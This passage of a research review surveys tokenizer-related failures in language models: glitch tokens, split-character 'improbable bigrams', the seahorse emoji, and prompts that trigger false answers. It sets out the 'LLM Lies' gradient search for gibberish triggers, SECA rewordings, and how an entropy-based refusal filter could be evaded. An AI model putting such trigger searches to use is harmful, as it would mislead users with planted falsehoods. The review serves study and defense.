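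Testing only the top 2% is unlikely to account for the rest, since Land and Bartolo confirmed just 0.4% of OLMo's tokens as faulty when they tested them all. The difficulty of the repetition test probably matters more. Land and Bartolo surround the token with copies of itself and pass it if the model gives the right answer even a 1% chance. *GlitchPatch* just tells the model to repeat the string and requires an exact match. Many tokens begin with a space, and Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a space after a quotation mark, even with normal tokens. A strict byte-for-byte comparison would count this as a failure.

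*GlitchPatch* also covers entries that Land and Bartolo leave out, such as unreachable tokens, which can raise its rate even though no user could type them. The 12–20% figure is best read as the share of vocabulary entries on which a model failed at least one strict test, and the 0.1–1% figure as a conservative estimate of the share that received almost no training.

Neither figure measures how often users encounter a faulty token, because a vocabulary lists every token once, however rare it is in writing. Tang and colleagues counted glitch tokens in four standard tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Across the ten models, only 1.9% of the questions contained one. The share was 0.6% for school mathematics problems and 7.6% for programming tasks, where unusual names are more common. Most of the tokens did no visible harm in these tests either. The researchers were able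 to replace them with ordinary tokens that spell the same text in 489 questions, and the result changed between right and wrong in only seven.

### Is a miscounted token faulty?

Between 15.05% and 29.49% of each model's glitch tokens failed only the length task. The model could repeat and spell such a token correctly but gave the wrong number of characters.

There is a good case for leaving these tokens out. *The “spelling miracle”*, a forum post about GPT-3, calls a model "character blind" if it receives numbers rather than letters. GPT-3 received " mayonnaise" as three numbers, and the post argues that it is surprising the model could spell at all. On this view, miscounting is a general weakness of models that read tokens and doesn't mean that a particular token is defective.

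Tang and colleagues reply that the failures are largely specific to certain tokens. At least 80–88% of each vocabulary passes the length task, so the models can evidently count characters in most cases. This is a fair answer to the claim that models can't count at all, but it doesn't show that the remaining tokens are badly trained. Long strings are harder to count than short ones, so a model moderately good at counting would also fail on some tokens and pass on most. Comparing tokens of equal length would be more convincing.

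The published counts include two Llama 3.1 models that share a tokenizer, and two Gemma 4 models that also share one. Within each pair, a string that is a single token in the smaller model is also a single token in the larger one. If the token alone caused the failures, the larger model should fail on it about as often as the smaller one.

| Failures | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Change | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-31B | Change |
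|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% | 23,464 | 21,740 | −7% |
| Length only | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% | 13,135 | 6,485 | −51% |

Repetition failures hardly fall in the larger models, while length-only failures fall by about half. This suggests that repetition failures come mostly from the tokens and that length-only failures depend much more on how capable the model is. This isn't proof, because a larger model may also learn more from a token's few appearances in training.

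Tang and colleagues repeated their analysis with two stricter definitions of a glitch token. One counted only tokens that failed repetition, and the other counted tokens that failed repetition or spelling. The four repair methods they compared ranked in the same order under every definition, but the number of faulty tokens changed considerably. Without the length task, the range across the ten models fell from 11.86–19.50% to 9.5–13.8%.

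For durability, it makes sense to report length-only failures separately. A wrong count matters to someone who asks for one, but it gives little reason to expect the model to misunderstand the same string in an ordinary question. A repetition failure is more worrying, because quoting a name, copying a database field and completing a line of code all require the model to reproduce text it received.

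### Closed models

Outsiders can't use most of these methods on a closed model. They have no embeddings to rank and no gradients to guide a search, and a service that returns only text doesn't provide the probabilities that Land and Bartolo's 1% rule requires. They can still send prompts and check the replies, which is all that the three GlitchQuiz tasks require. Li and colleagues included GPT-4 in their study. Running all three tasks on a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would take 600,000 requests, though, so a list of tokens likely to be faulty saves a lot of time and money.

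OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and some open-weight models use nearly the same ones. Land and Bartolo took tokens that were under-trained in those models and tested them on OpenAI's models. They put the strings into a list of "passwords" in a short program and asked the model to move each to its own line without changing it. This format gave fewer false alarms than others they tried. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of the strings, and some then couldn't tell their wrong copies from the originals. GPT-4o uses a different tokenizer, but an inspection of its vocabulary revealed new faulty tokens, including several that seem to come from Chinese advertisements.

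Anthropic had released a tokenizer for Claude 2 but no weights, so Land and Bartolo looked for long tokens that are part of even longer ones, which are often left over from BPE's merging. For example, "CandidateFaciNum" is part of "iCandidateFaciNum". Some of these tokens caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer. Claude 3 may still have other faulty tokens, but without its tokenizer, an outsider can't tell whether a string reaches the model as one token or several, or produce a complete list of tokens to test.

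Failures can reveal which tokenizer a closed model uses. Mistral's "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fits a leak suggesting that Mistral built it from a Llama 2 model. But a failed copy doesn't prove that a token is under-trained, since a model may alter a string for other reasons, such as to correct an apparent spelling mistake. Only the provider of a closed model can compare the reply with the embeddings and the training data. Tang and colleagues say they reported their GlitchQuiz findings to nine affected providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

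## Why do some combinations fail when each token alone works?

Most new combinations of tokens cause no trouble, since almost every sentence puts familiar tokens in an order the model has never seen. The clearest exceptions involve incomplete tokens, which hold only part of a character. Together, two of them can form valid text that almost never occurred in training. A model may then be unable to copy that text, even if each token was common in training.

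### How a tokenizer cuts a character in two

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the most widely used standard, an English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, most Chinese characters three and most emoji four. In a character with several bytes, the starting byte indicates how many there are, and the rest are continuation bytes.

The letter "é" takes two bytes, C3 and A9 in hexadecimal. C3 is the first byte of 64 characters, including "è" (C3 A8), "ñ" (C3 B1) and "ü" (C3 BC), and isn't a character by itself. A token that ends in C3 therefore depends on the next token to complete the character.

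Byte-level BPE creates such tokens because it merges bytes that often occur together without checking where characters begin and end. Suppose that a text contains "né" 500 times and "nè" 400 times, with no other accented letters (the numbers are invented). BPE would count these pairs:

| Pair | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| n + C3 | 900 |
| C3 + A9 | 500 |
| C3 + A8 | 400 |

The tokenizer first merges n with the byte C3, which creates a token for the letter n and half of an accented letter. Later merges add A9 or A8 and produce whole tokens for "né" and "nè", but the incomplete token stays in the vocabulary. If a user types the German word "Menü", the tokenizer splits its last two letters into `n C3` and `BC`.

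A tokenizer that works with bytes can encode any text, because the 256 byte values are enough to write all 154,998 characters in version 16 of Unicode, the international list of characters. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that incomplete tokens made up about 1% of the vocabulary of each of the five models they examined that use such tokenizers.

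### How Jang and colleagues built the pairs

Jang and colleagues suspected that incomplete tokens are fragile for two reasons. They can only appear next to tokens that supply the missing bytes, so a model encounters them with a limited range of neighbours. They are also ambiguous, because unrelated characters can begin with the same bytes, and the model needs the neighbouring token to determine which character is meant. It may fail to do so if that neighbour is unfamiliar.

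To test this, they looked for improbable bigrams, pairs of incomplete tokens that form valid text together but almost never meet in training data:

1. They sorted the incomplete tokens into prefixes, which end partway through a character, and suffixes, which begin partway through one.
2. They joined each prefix to suffixes that supply the right number of missing bytes.
3. They converted each pair to text and tokenized it again, keeping the pair only if the same two tokens came back. This removed invalid characters and text that the tokenizer would normally split another way.
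4. They chose pairs whose text mixes writing systems, such as Hebrew and Korean, on the assumption that the model had hardly ever seen them together.

The third check ensures that a user can produce any of these pairs by entering ordinary text. The table shows the number of valid pairs before the researchers looked for mixed writing systems.

| Model | Vocabulary | Incomplete tokens | Valid pairs |
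|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | 1,224 | 71,000 |
| Exaone 3.0 | 102,000 | 1,222 | 36,000 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,000 | 1,320 | 39,000 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 131,000 | 1,307 | 135,000 |
| Command-R | 255,000 | 2,956 | 1,479,000 |

One example is "サーミ能", which the tokenizer splits in the middle of the third character, ミ. The first token contains サー and the first two bytes of ミ, while the second contains the last byte of ミ and all of 能. This string is probably rare, but ordinary Japanese text mixes the same two scripts all the time, so mixed writing systems are only a rough sign of rarity.

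### Ruling out under-trained tokens

Under-trained tokens can cause the same kind of failure, so Jang and colleagues had to exclude them. They ranked each model's vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's embedding measures and discarded the half that looked less trained. From the other half, they built up to 100 improbable bigrams per model, but only 71 for Mistral-Nemo.

Each improbable bigram also had a control pair, which replaced both tokens with complete tokens that ranked slightly lower. If a lack of training caused the failures, the control pairs should have failed at least as often.

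The researchers put every phrase into four prompts. In one, they told the model to repeat the phrase exactly. In another, they asked what it meant, and in a third, they mentioned having heard about it today and asked whether the model knew its meaning. The fourth involved usernames. They designed all four to make the model repeat the phrase, and counted a failure only if it never did so correctly. A user who sent just one of these prompts would therefore see at least as many failures. The models always output their most probable next token.

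| Model | Improbable bigrams | Control pairs | Same phrases, different split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

All five models failed far more often on the improbable bigrams than on the control pairs. But the control pairs, though similarly trained, didn't necessarily use similar writing systems, so this comparison alone can't show whether the incomplete tokens or the unusual mix of scripts caused the failures.

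The paper calls these failures hallucinations, but the test measured only whether a model could copy the phrase. The researchers sometimes saw models confidently explain terms that probably don't exist. They didn't count these cases because they couldn't judge all the languages the phrases covered, and because models already make many mistakes about ordinary terms in less common languages.

### The same phrase with a different split

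The last column of the table shows a more decisive experiment. Jang and colleagues kept each phrase the same but split it at character boundaries before tokenizing it, so that no token contained part of a character. For example, the model received "サーミ能" as サー, ミ and 能, in that order.

Four of the five models failed less often with the new split. In Llama 3.1, failures fell from 48% to 5%, a relative reduction of 90%. The reduction was 98% in Mistral-Nemo, 64% in Qwen2.5 and 35% in Exaone. These models improved even though the new split gave them more tokens to copy and they had little or no training on it, since the tokenizer would never have produced it.

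The phrases were just as strange as before and the models' weights hadn't changed, so the way the tokenizer cut the characters must have caused most of the failures in Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo. Exaone still failed on half of the phrases after the cut was removed, which suggests that it also has trouble copying unusual text in general.

Command-R is an exception because its failures rose from 49% to 55%. All 100 of its phrases contained Hebrew, and 81 combined Hebrew with Korean. To see whether this combination was responsible, the researchers tried 38 phrases combining Hebrew and Korean on Llama 3.1. The new split reduced failures from 32 to 20, so the language pair doesn't explain why Command-R got worse. The researchers suggest that Command-R's vocabulary, about twice the size of the other models', affected how its tokens were trained, but they didn't test this.

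The 20 remaining failures in Llama 3.1 are still high compared with its 5% in the main experiment, probably because the better-trained half of its vocabulary has no tokens that produce Hebrew. The Hebrew phrases must have relied on less-trained tokens, which could cause errors under either split.

The experiments also don't directly show that each token works by itself. Nobody can type half a character and ask a model to repeat it, so the evidence that these tokens are sound comes from their embeddings. Pairing the same incomplete tokens with familiar neighbours would test more directly whether the combination is at fault. A copying test can't fully separate reading from writing either, because a model that copies one token at a time has to both read and write the improbable pair.

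The failure rates apply to phrases that the researchers built to be difficult, so they don't show how often users encounter the problem.

### Models often cope with unusual splits

The success of the alternative split fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that chat models can often handle randomly split English questions. The researchers made these splits by repeatedly dividing tokens into smaller valid ones, with every possible result equally likely. They also split the same questions into single characters.

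A random split usually changes the tokenization much more than a stray space does. The eight possible splits of " cat", for example, contain 2.5 tokens on average, compared with one in the canonical tokenization. Llama-3.1-8B still kept 87.7% of its normal performance with random splits and 79.4% when the text was split into single characters. With single characters, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8%, but OLMo-2-7B kept only 62.0%.

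The results behind these averages vary widely between tests. On an easy set of school science questions, random splits lowered Qwen's score by 2.2 percentage points and OLMo's by 37. Qwen's score fell by 16.8 points on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, but by only 3.7 on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

Single-character tokens sometimes improved accuracy. Llama's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Separate characters probably make spelling easier to detect, which matters in both tasks.

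Zheng and colleagues also tested their explanation that models understand such text but treat it as misspelled. When they asked the chat model to repeat an unusually split word and correct any typing errors, it got 92.0% right. When they showed it a correctly spelled word with an unusual split alongside a real misspelling and asked which was misspelled, it chose correctly only 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

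### The ability differs between languages

Ghosh and Jyothi studied 27 languages using six tests of reading, knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They split the text into tokens at random, choosing from all the splits that spell it, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They did this to the whole question, including its instructions and answer options, but left the system prompt and the chat template's special tokens unchanged.

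The table compares the relative losses in the two studies. The figures for English come from subtracting the published retention rates from 100%.

| Model | Questions | Loss with random splits | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | English | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 languages | 23.7% | 41.0% |
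| Qwen3-8B | 27 languages | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 languages | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, and its losses are about twice as large across the 27 languages as in English, though this ratio is only approximate because the studies used different tests. But Ghosh and Jyothi also found a gap within their own experiment. English was comparatively stable, while Llama's performance in German, French and Portuguese fell substantially as the splits became finer. Qwen3 handled French and Portuguese well, so the effect depends on the model as well as the language.

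The position of the cuts matters even when the number of tokens hardly changes. A finer split makes the input longer, and the extra length alone might confuse a model. But most of the loss remained in a repeat of one test that used only splits within 5% of the canonical length.

They also tested whether unusual splits affect a model's internal representation of a sentence. They took the list of numbers the model computed at the sentence's last token and searched for the most similar list among sentences in another language. The closest match was the correct translation more often with the canonical tokenization than with random splits or single characters. Thai was the most sensitive language, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean were generally less affected, perhaps because their normal tokens are already close to single characters. The result suggests that unusual splits affect more than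 the wording of the reply, although Zheng and colleagues found that Llama still recognized most English words.

Larger models lost somewhat less. On reading questions, the loss from random splits fell from 14.6% in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 10.8% in the 14-billion-parameter version. On mathematics it fell from 21.1% to 16.2%. The smallest model often ignored the system instructions on multiple-choice tests even with normal tokens, so we can learn little about unusual splits from its scores there.

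The averages leave out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian, because Qwen3's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, which left few other splits to try. The study therefore provides little evidence about some of the languages that tokenizers serve worst. Ghosh and Jyothi also caution that they can't separate the effects of a language's share of the training data from those of its share of the vocabulary.

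### Why the findings don't conflict

Whether a combination works seems to depend on whether its pieces carry usable information and whether the model learned to combine them in training. Models can handle an English word well even when it is split in a way the tokenizer would never produce, probably because the pieces are letters or familiar fragments that also appear in misspellings, abbreviations and rare words. Models often fail on improbable bigrams, even though these are normal tokenizer output, probably because each token contains only part of a character and is of little use unless the model recognizes the other part.

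Two results for Llama-3.1-8B support this explanation. The model failed to repeat about 8% of unusually split English words in a test by Zheng and colleagues. In a test by Jang and colleagues, it failed to repeat 5% of strange phrases when they were split between characters, and 48% when the same phrases contained incomplete tokens. One test used a single prompt and the other counted a failure only if the model failed on all four prompts, but in both, the failure rate was low when the tokens contained whole characters.

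The type of task also affects the numbers. A model can usually answer a long question despite misreading one word, because the rest of the question contains enough clues, but it fails a copying task if it gets a single character wrong. The 48% failure rate and the 12.3% loss on English questions therefore measure different kinds of damage.

All the models in these studies have published weights, so researchers can choose the tokens directly. Closed services normally accept text and tokenize it themselves. An outsider can still send an improbable bigram to a closed model if its tokenizer is public, but can't easily repeat the comparison between different token splits of the same text.

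### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, users found that several chatbots answered that a seahorse emoji exists but couldn't produce it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, published a reply in which a model tries a fish, a unicorn, and a horse beside a wave, rejecting each one. The model also gives U+1F9AB, the code for the beaver emoji.

Unicode has never included a seahorse emoji. Sephton (2026), in *Long time no sea*, found one in the manual for a Japanese word processor from 1988, but many people falsely remember seeing one on modern devices. Theia Vogel's post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* is the original technical analysis of the chatbots' behaviour. In a passage quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Vogel suggests that models may have picked up this false memory from their training data, and may also have generalized from the many other sea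 animals that do have emoji.

Vogel used a logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which tokens score highest at each one. The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation of the failure. Before writing a token, the model produces a list of numbers that represents what should come next. The output step compares this list with the output embedding of every token and gives the closest matches the highest scores. For a seahorse emoji, the list combines the ideas "seahorse" and "emoji", but no token in the vocabulary matches both.

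In a simplified example with three invented features, the model's list is (1, 1, 1) for sea, horse and emoji, and each score is the sum of the matching features.

| Possible output | Sea | Horse | Emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

When no emoji matches exactly, the model writes a similar one. That wrong emoji becomes part of the text the model is continuing, and a correction is likely to come next. The new attempt fails for the same reason, which can lead to a long series of wrong answers.

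Unicode has no seahorse emoji, so there are no bytes for a model to write and no sequence of tokens would be correct. A missing token alone wouldn't cause this failure, because models can write many characters that have no token of their own by writing their bytes in several tokens.

Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, argues that the seahorse emoji failure isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense, because the model represents the right idea but can't output it. That describes the wrong emoji well, but the failure starts with the model's earlier claim that a seahorse emoji exists, which is still a hallucination.

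A request for a seahorse emoji differs from an input trigger, such as an improbable bigram, because it contains only ordinary words, which the model reads correctly. Splitting a bigram into different tokens often lets the model reply correctly, but splitting the emoji request differently wouldn't supply the missing character. The correct reply is that there is no seahorse emoji, so the failure reflects a false belief more than a lack of durability.

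Newer models may have learned that there is no seahorse emoji. In *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, an undated page from the AI company Opper, five models, including GPT-5.4, all answered "No". This is weak evidence, since the models were only asked whether the emoji exists, and one, Sonar Pro, cited a website that gives the answer.

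## Can meaningless text make a model give false answers?

Meaningless text can make a model give false answers, most reliably when someone has searched for text that does so. *LLM Lies* (Yao, Ning and colleagues, 2023) found strings of apparently random tokens that made a chatbot claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 US presidential election. Nonsense that nobody has tuned has a weaker effect. In eight recent models, it usually left overall accuracy almost unchanged but made some questions harder and others easier.

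### The hallucination attack

Yao and colleagues started with common-sense questions and the correct answers that a model gave. They changed part of each answer to make a false target sentence, for example by putting Donald Trump in place of Joe Biden. A program then looked for an input x that made the target sentence y as probable as possible. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the input and on the tokens before it:

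p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a false sentence has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the sentence has a probability of 0.045. If a change to the input raises the first probability to 0.8 and leaves the others alone, the probability of the sentence rises to 0.36.

The search repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient, which shows how small changes to each input token's embedding would affect the (log) probability of the target sentence.
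2. For each position in the input, list the replacement tokens with the highest estimated gain, (e of new token − e of old token) · gradient.
3. Build a random sample of prompts that each make one of these replacements, and measure how probable the target sentence is after each.
4. Keep the best prompt and start again.

The estimate in step 2 is a linear approximation like the one in GlitchMiner, and this search needs the model's weights too.

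Yao and colleagues ran the search in two ways. One started from the original question and could replace only a few tokens, while the other started from random tokens and could replace any of them. For a question about who founded Apple, the random start led to "just OUT by baz pom door PrivateTHE roof Who MAC founderuby". Given this prompt, Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, replied that the founder was Barry Diller. People judged whether each reply matched the false target.

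| Model | Altered question | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 92.31% | 80.77% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 53.85% | 30.77% |

These rates correspond to 24, 21, 14 and 8 successes out of 26, so the test probably had only 26 questions. Longer strings give the search more positions to change, and they worked better on Llama 2, where the success rate rose from 23.08% with 10 random tokens to 65.38% with 30.

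The triggers are less meaningless than they look. The model first replied to random tokens with confusion, and it named Barry Diller only after the search added helpful tokens such as "Barry". Other triggers contain "Vincent" for the claim that Vincent van Gogh painted the Mona Lisa, or "NY" for the claim that New York is the US capital. Some of the altered questions also ask something different, although a test of durability requires the task to stay the same. In the question about when the Second World War started, "when" became "where".

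Llama 2 sometimes corrected itself partway through a reply. For example, it named Charles Dickens as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*, then added that Shakespeare had actually written the play.

### Refusing to answer when the first token is uncertain

Yao and colleagues noticed that Vicuna usually gave one token a high probability of starting its reply to an ordinary question, but spread the probability more evenly after a trigger. They therefore proposed that a model should refuse to answer if the entropy of its first token, the same measure of uncertainty that GlitchMiner uses, is above a threshold. Their threshold of 1.6 is about the entropy of an even choice among five tokens, assuming natural logarithms.

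With this threshold, Vicuna still answered all the ordinary questions. It refused 61.5% of the altered questions and 46.1% of the random-token prompts. A lower threshold would stop more triggers but also block ordinary questions.

False alarms could be more common in normal use than this test suggests. The ordinary prompts were factual questions with one correct answer, and answers to such questions tend to open predictably. A story can begin in many good ways, so its first token may have high entropy even though nothing is wrong. An attacker who knew about the threshold could try to evade it by searching for triggers that keep the first token's entropy low.

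### Are hallucinations adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a model fail. Yao and colleagues argue that hallucinations may be another form of the same thing, and that they are a fundamental characteristic of language models. They support this with a theorem about attention, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens. In simplified form, an attention block produces a weighted average:

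output = A₁V(e₁) + A₂V(e₂) + … + AₗV(eₗ), where A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₗ = 1

Here e₁ to eₗ are the embeddings of the input tokens, V is a fixed transformation, and the A values are the weights. If we replace every embedding with the embedding of a target token t, the output is V(eₜ) whatever the weights are, because a weighted average of identical items is that item.

The theorem is correct, but it relies on overwriting the whole input with copies of the target, so it doesn't show that small changes are enough. It also allows any embedding, whereas a user can enter only tokens from the vocabulary. In an experiment that also allowed any embedding, Yao and colleagues made Vicuna produce 99.86% of its 32,000 tokens. This shows that the input can steer a model towards almost any output, true or false, so the result can't explain why an ordinary question gets a false answer.

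A trigger found by search proves that some input can make the model state a falsehood someone chose in advance. Ordinary hallucinations happen without a trigger, and nobody chooses what the model gets wrong. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-3B multiple-choice questions for which it rated the correct option most probable. They asked each question up to 30 times without changing the wording. For 48.2% of the questions, the model chose a wrong option at least once and gave a false or unfaithful explanation for it.

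In both kinds of error, the model writes a probable continuation without a built-in check that it is true. But triggers found by search are of little help in predicting which ordinary questions the model will get wrong.

### Pseudo-words in front of a question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested nonsense text that nobody had tuned to cause errors. They generated 10,000 pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight lowercase letters, excluding strings common in English. They used these to make ten passages of about 10,000 tokens each, and put a passage in a separate message before the question.

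The 1,690 questions came from four tests: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered every question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them (twice with each passage). The models either didn't reason before answering or used their lowest reasoning setting.

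Let Δᵢ be the change in the share of correct answers to question i. Zhang and colleagues report three averages:

- average change = the mean of Δᵢ over all questions
- instability = the mean of |Δᵢ|, which ignores whether the change is up or down
- worst-tenth drop = the mean fall among the 10% of questions that fell most

Suppose one question goes from 90% correct to 50%, and another from 40% to 80%. The average change is zero, but the instability is 40 percentage points. Instability is similar to a flip rate, except that it compares shares of repeated answers rather than single answers.

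Some of the measured instability is due to chance, as with a flip rate. To estimate this noise, the researchers drew both sets of 20 answers at random from the answers given without pseudo-words and computed the same measures. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average from the raw instability. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the raw instability was 6.7 points and the noise was 2.1, so the corrected instability was 4.6 points.

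The table gives the corrected results for MMLU-Pro. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without pseudo-words | Average change | Instability | Worst-tenth drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
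| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Across all four tests, accuracy changed by 3 points or less in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and test. The largest exceptions were Gemini, which gained 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek, which lost 5.9 on SimpleQA. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

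Picking the worst tenth of questions can exaggerate the drop, because some are there through bad luck. To check this, the researchers used half of the answers to choose the questions and the other half to measure the drop. Measured this way, GPT-5.4's drop on MMLU-Pro was 29.0 points, so bad luck doesn't explain it.

Some of the changes were factual errors. GPT-5.4 correctly answered that Liverpool came second in its Champions League group in 2018–19, but it answered Napoli when pseudo-words preceded the question. A language model used to classify the errors labelled 96% of the SimpleQA answers that became wrong as involving a false fact. Calculation errors were more common on MMLU-Pro. When GPT-5.4 had to compute 22 ÷ 2 + 9, it began with the wrong answer, 19, both with and without the pseudo-words. It corrected itself to 20 when it worked through the sum without them, but with them it wrote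 that 11 + 9 = 19.

### Different models fail on different questions

The pseudo-words affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, and their most affected questions overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. If each model's worst tenth contains 50 of the 500 questions, two models would share about five by chance, and the published overlap corresponds to about eight. A list of one model's fragile questions is therefore almost useless for predicting another's.

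Random noise could hide a real correlation between models, so Zhang and colleagues also split each model's answers into two halves and measured the changes separately in each. On MMLU-Pro, the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. The changes are thus stable within a model, even though models don't share them.

The model's uncertainty modestly predicted which answers would change (a rank correlation of 0.21), but not whether the change would help or hurt. This fits the earlier finding that disturbances most easily overturn answers that were nearly tied. Ambiguous wording didn't predict which answers would change.

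Pseudo-words aren't unusually harmful compared with other kinds of added text. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 with random tokens, web pages, and earlier questions with answers. The questions and answers caused the most instability on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, perhaps because they look most like the task. The length of the added text also matters, though as few as ten tokens of pseudo-words had a measurable effect.

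Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tenth drop from 19.7 to 6.4. The drop on SimpleQA shrank less, from 11.8 to 7.6, which suggests that working through a problem helps more with calculation than with recalling a fact. GPT-5.4 also became much more stable with a little reasoning, but it still did much worse on some questions at its high reasoning setting. The main results therefore probably overstate the effect on models that reason before they answer.

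### How irrelevant text enters an answer

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, explain how a meaningful but irrelevant sentence can lead to a false answer. They asked Llama 3 to complete a statement about the original language of a work called *A Secret*, and it answered "French". When they put a sentence about the Honda Civic first, the model answered "Japanese".

They call this class-based misgeneralization. The question sets the class of answer, in this case a language. The model then combines that class with a feature from the irrelevant sentence, Honda's link to Japan, to get "Japanese". The answer is false but has the right form, so it is harder to spot than an answer of the wrong kind.

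The researchers paired about 27,600 unfinished factual statements with 3,900 irrelevant sentences and tested base models rather than chat models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but the answer changed in 38.3% of cases. That figure includes changes from one wrong answer to another, so we can't compare it directly with a flip rate.

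They then examined 500 answers that the irrelevant sentence had pushed into a model's top three candidates. In 71.0% of these, the answer both belonged to the class the question called for and used a recognizable feature of the irrelevant sentence. The rest didn't fully fit the explanation. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was influenced about as often as the smaller one, so size alone didn't remove the problem.

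Evidence from the models' intermediate layers also supports the explanation. In Llama 3, the general word "languages" scored highly in earlier layers, and specific languages scored higher in later ones. Information from the question and from the irrelevant sentence followed separate paths to the end of the prompt, and the stronger path determined the answer. To test this, the researchers took 1,000 cases in which the irrelevant sentence had determined the answer and blocked its path in two of the model's layers. In 465 of them, the answer switched to one based on the question. Blocking two random layers had a much smaller effect on the answers' probabilities. The path matters, but those two layers can't be the whole cause, since more than half of the answers didn't switch.

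This mechanism could also explain why "Barry" near "founder" led Vicuna to name Barry Diller, though Cheng and colleagues didn't study searched triggers. It doesn't explain the pseudo-word results, because a random string has no nationality or other feature to borrow. Models' tendency to favour tokens already in the prompt may not explain them either, since Zhang and colleagues point out that their pseudo-words have little overlap with the questions or answers. It is still unknown why random strings change particular answers.

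A familiar sentence pattern can also make a model answer meaningless text. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) gives the example of a model that has learned to answer "France" when asked where Paris is. The model can give the same answer to an incoherent sentence if the parts of speech come in the same order.

### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Liang and colleagues object that we can learn little from gibberish about how hallucinations arise in realistic use. Their method, SECA, searches for fluent rewordings. One language model rewords a question in several ways. The program keeps the versions that make a chosen wrong option more probable, and another language model rejects any that change the meaning. For example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" can become "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

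The study used 347 MMLU questions for which every model tested rated the correct option most probable. For comparison, it also ran GCG, a search that replaces tokens in much the same way as the hallucination attack and usually produces gibberish. The table shows how often each model gave at least one wrong option with a false or unfaithful explanation in 30 tries.

| Model | Original wording | SECA rewording | Gibberish search |
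|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.20% | 80.29% | 6.26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.52% | 81.24% | 9.86% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.19% | 36.86% | 0.57% |

The gibberish search did worse than leaving the question unchanged. Liang and colleagues explain that the search starts by adding a meaningless ending, which makes the chosen wrong option much less probable, and that further searching can't fully reverse the drop. This shows that gibberish isn't a dependable way to cause false answers, but it doesn't contradict the high success rates in *LLM Lies*, which used different models, questions and definitions of success.

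A score based on 30 tries is much higher than the chance of failure on any one try. If a model had an independent 2% chance of giving a false answer on each try, it would have about a 45% chance of giving at least one in 30 tries. The SECA figures therefore don't measure how often users who reword a question get a wrong answer.

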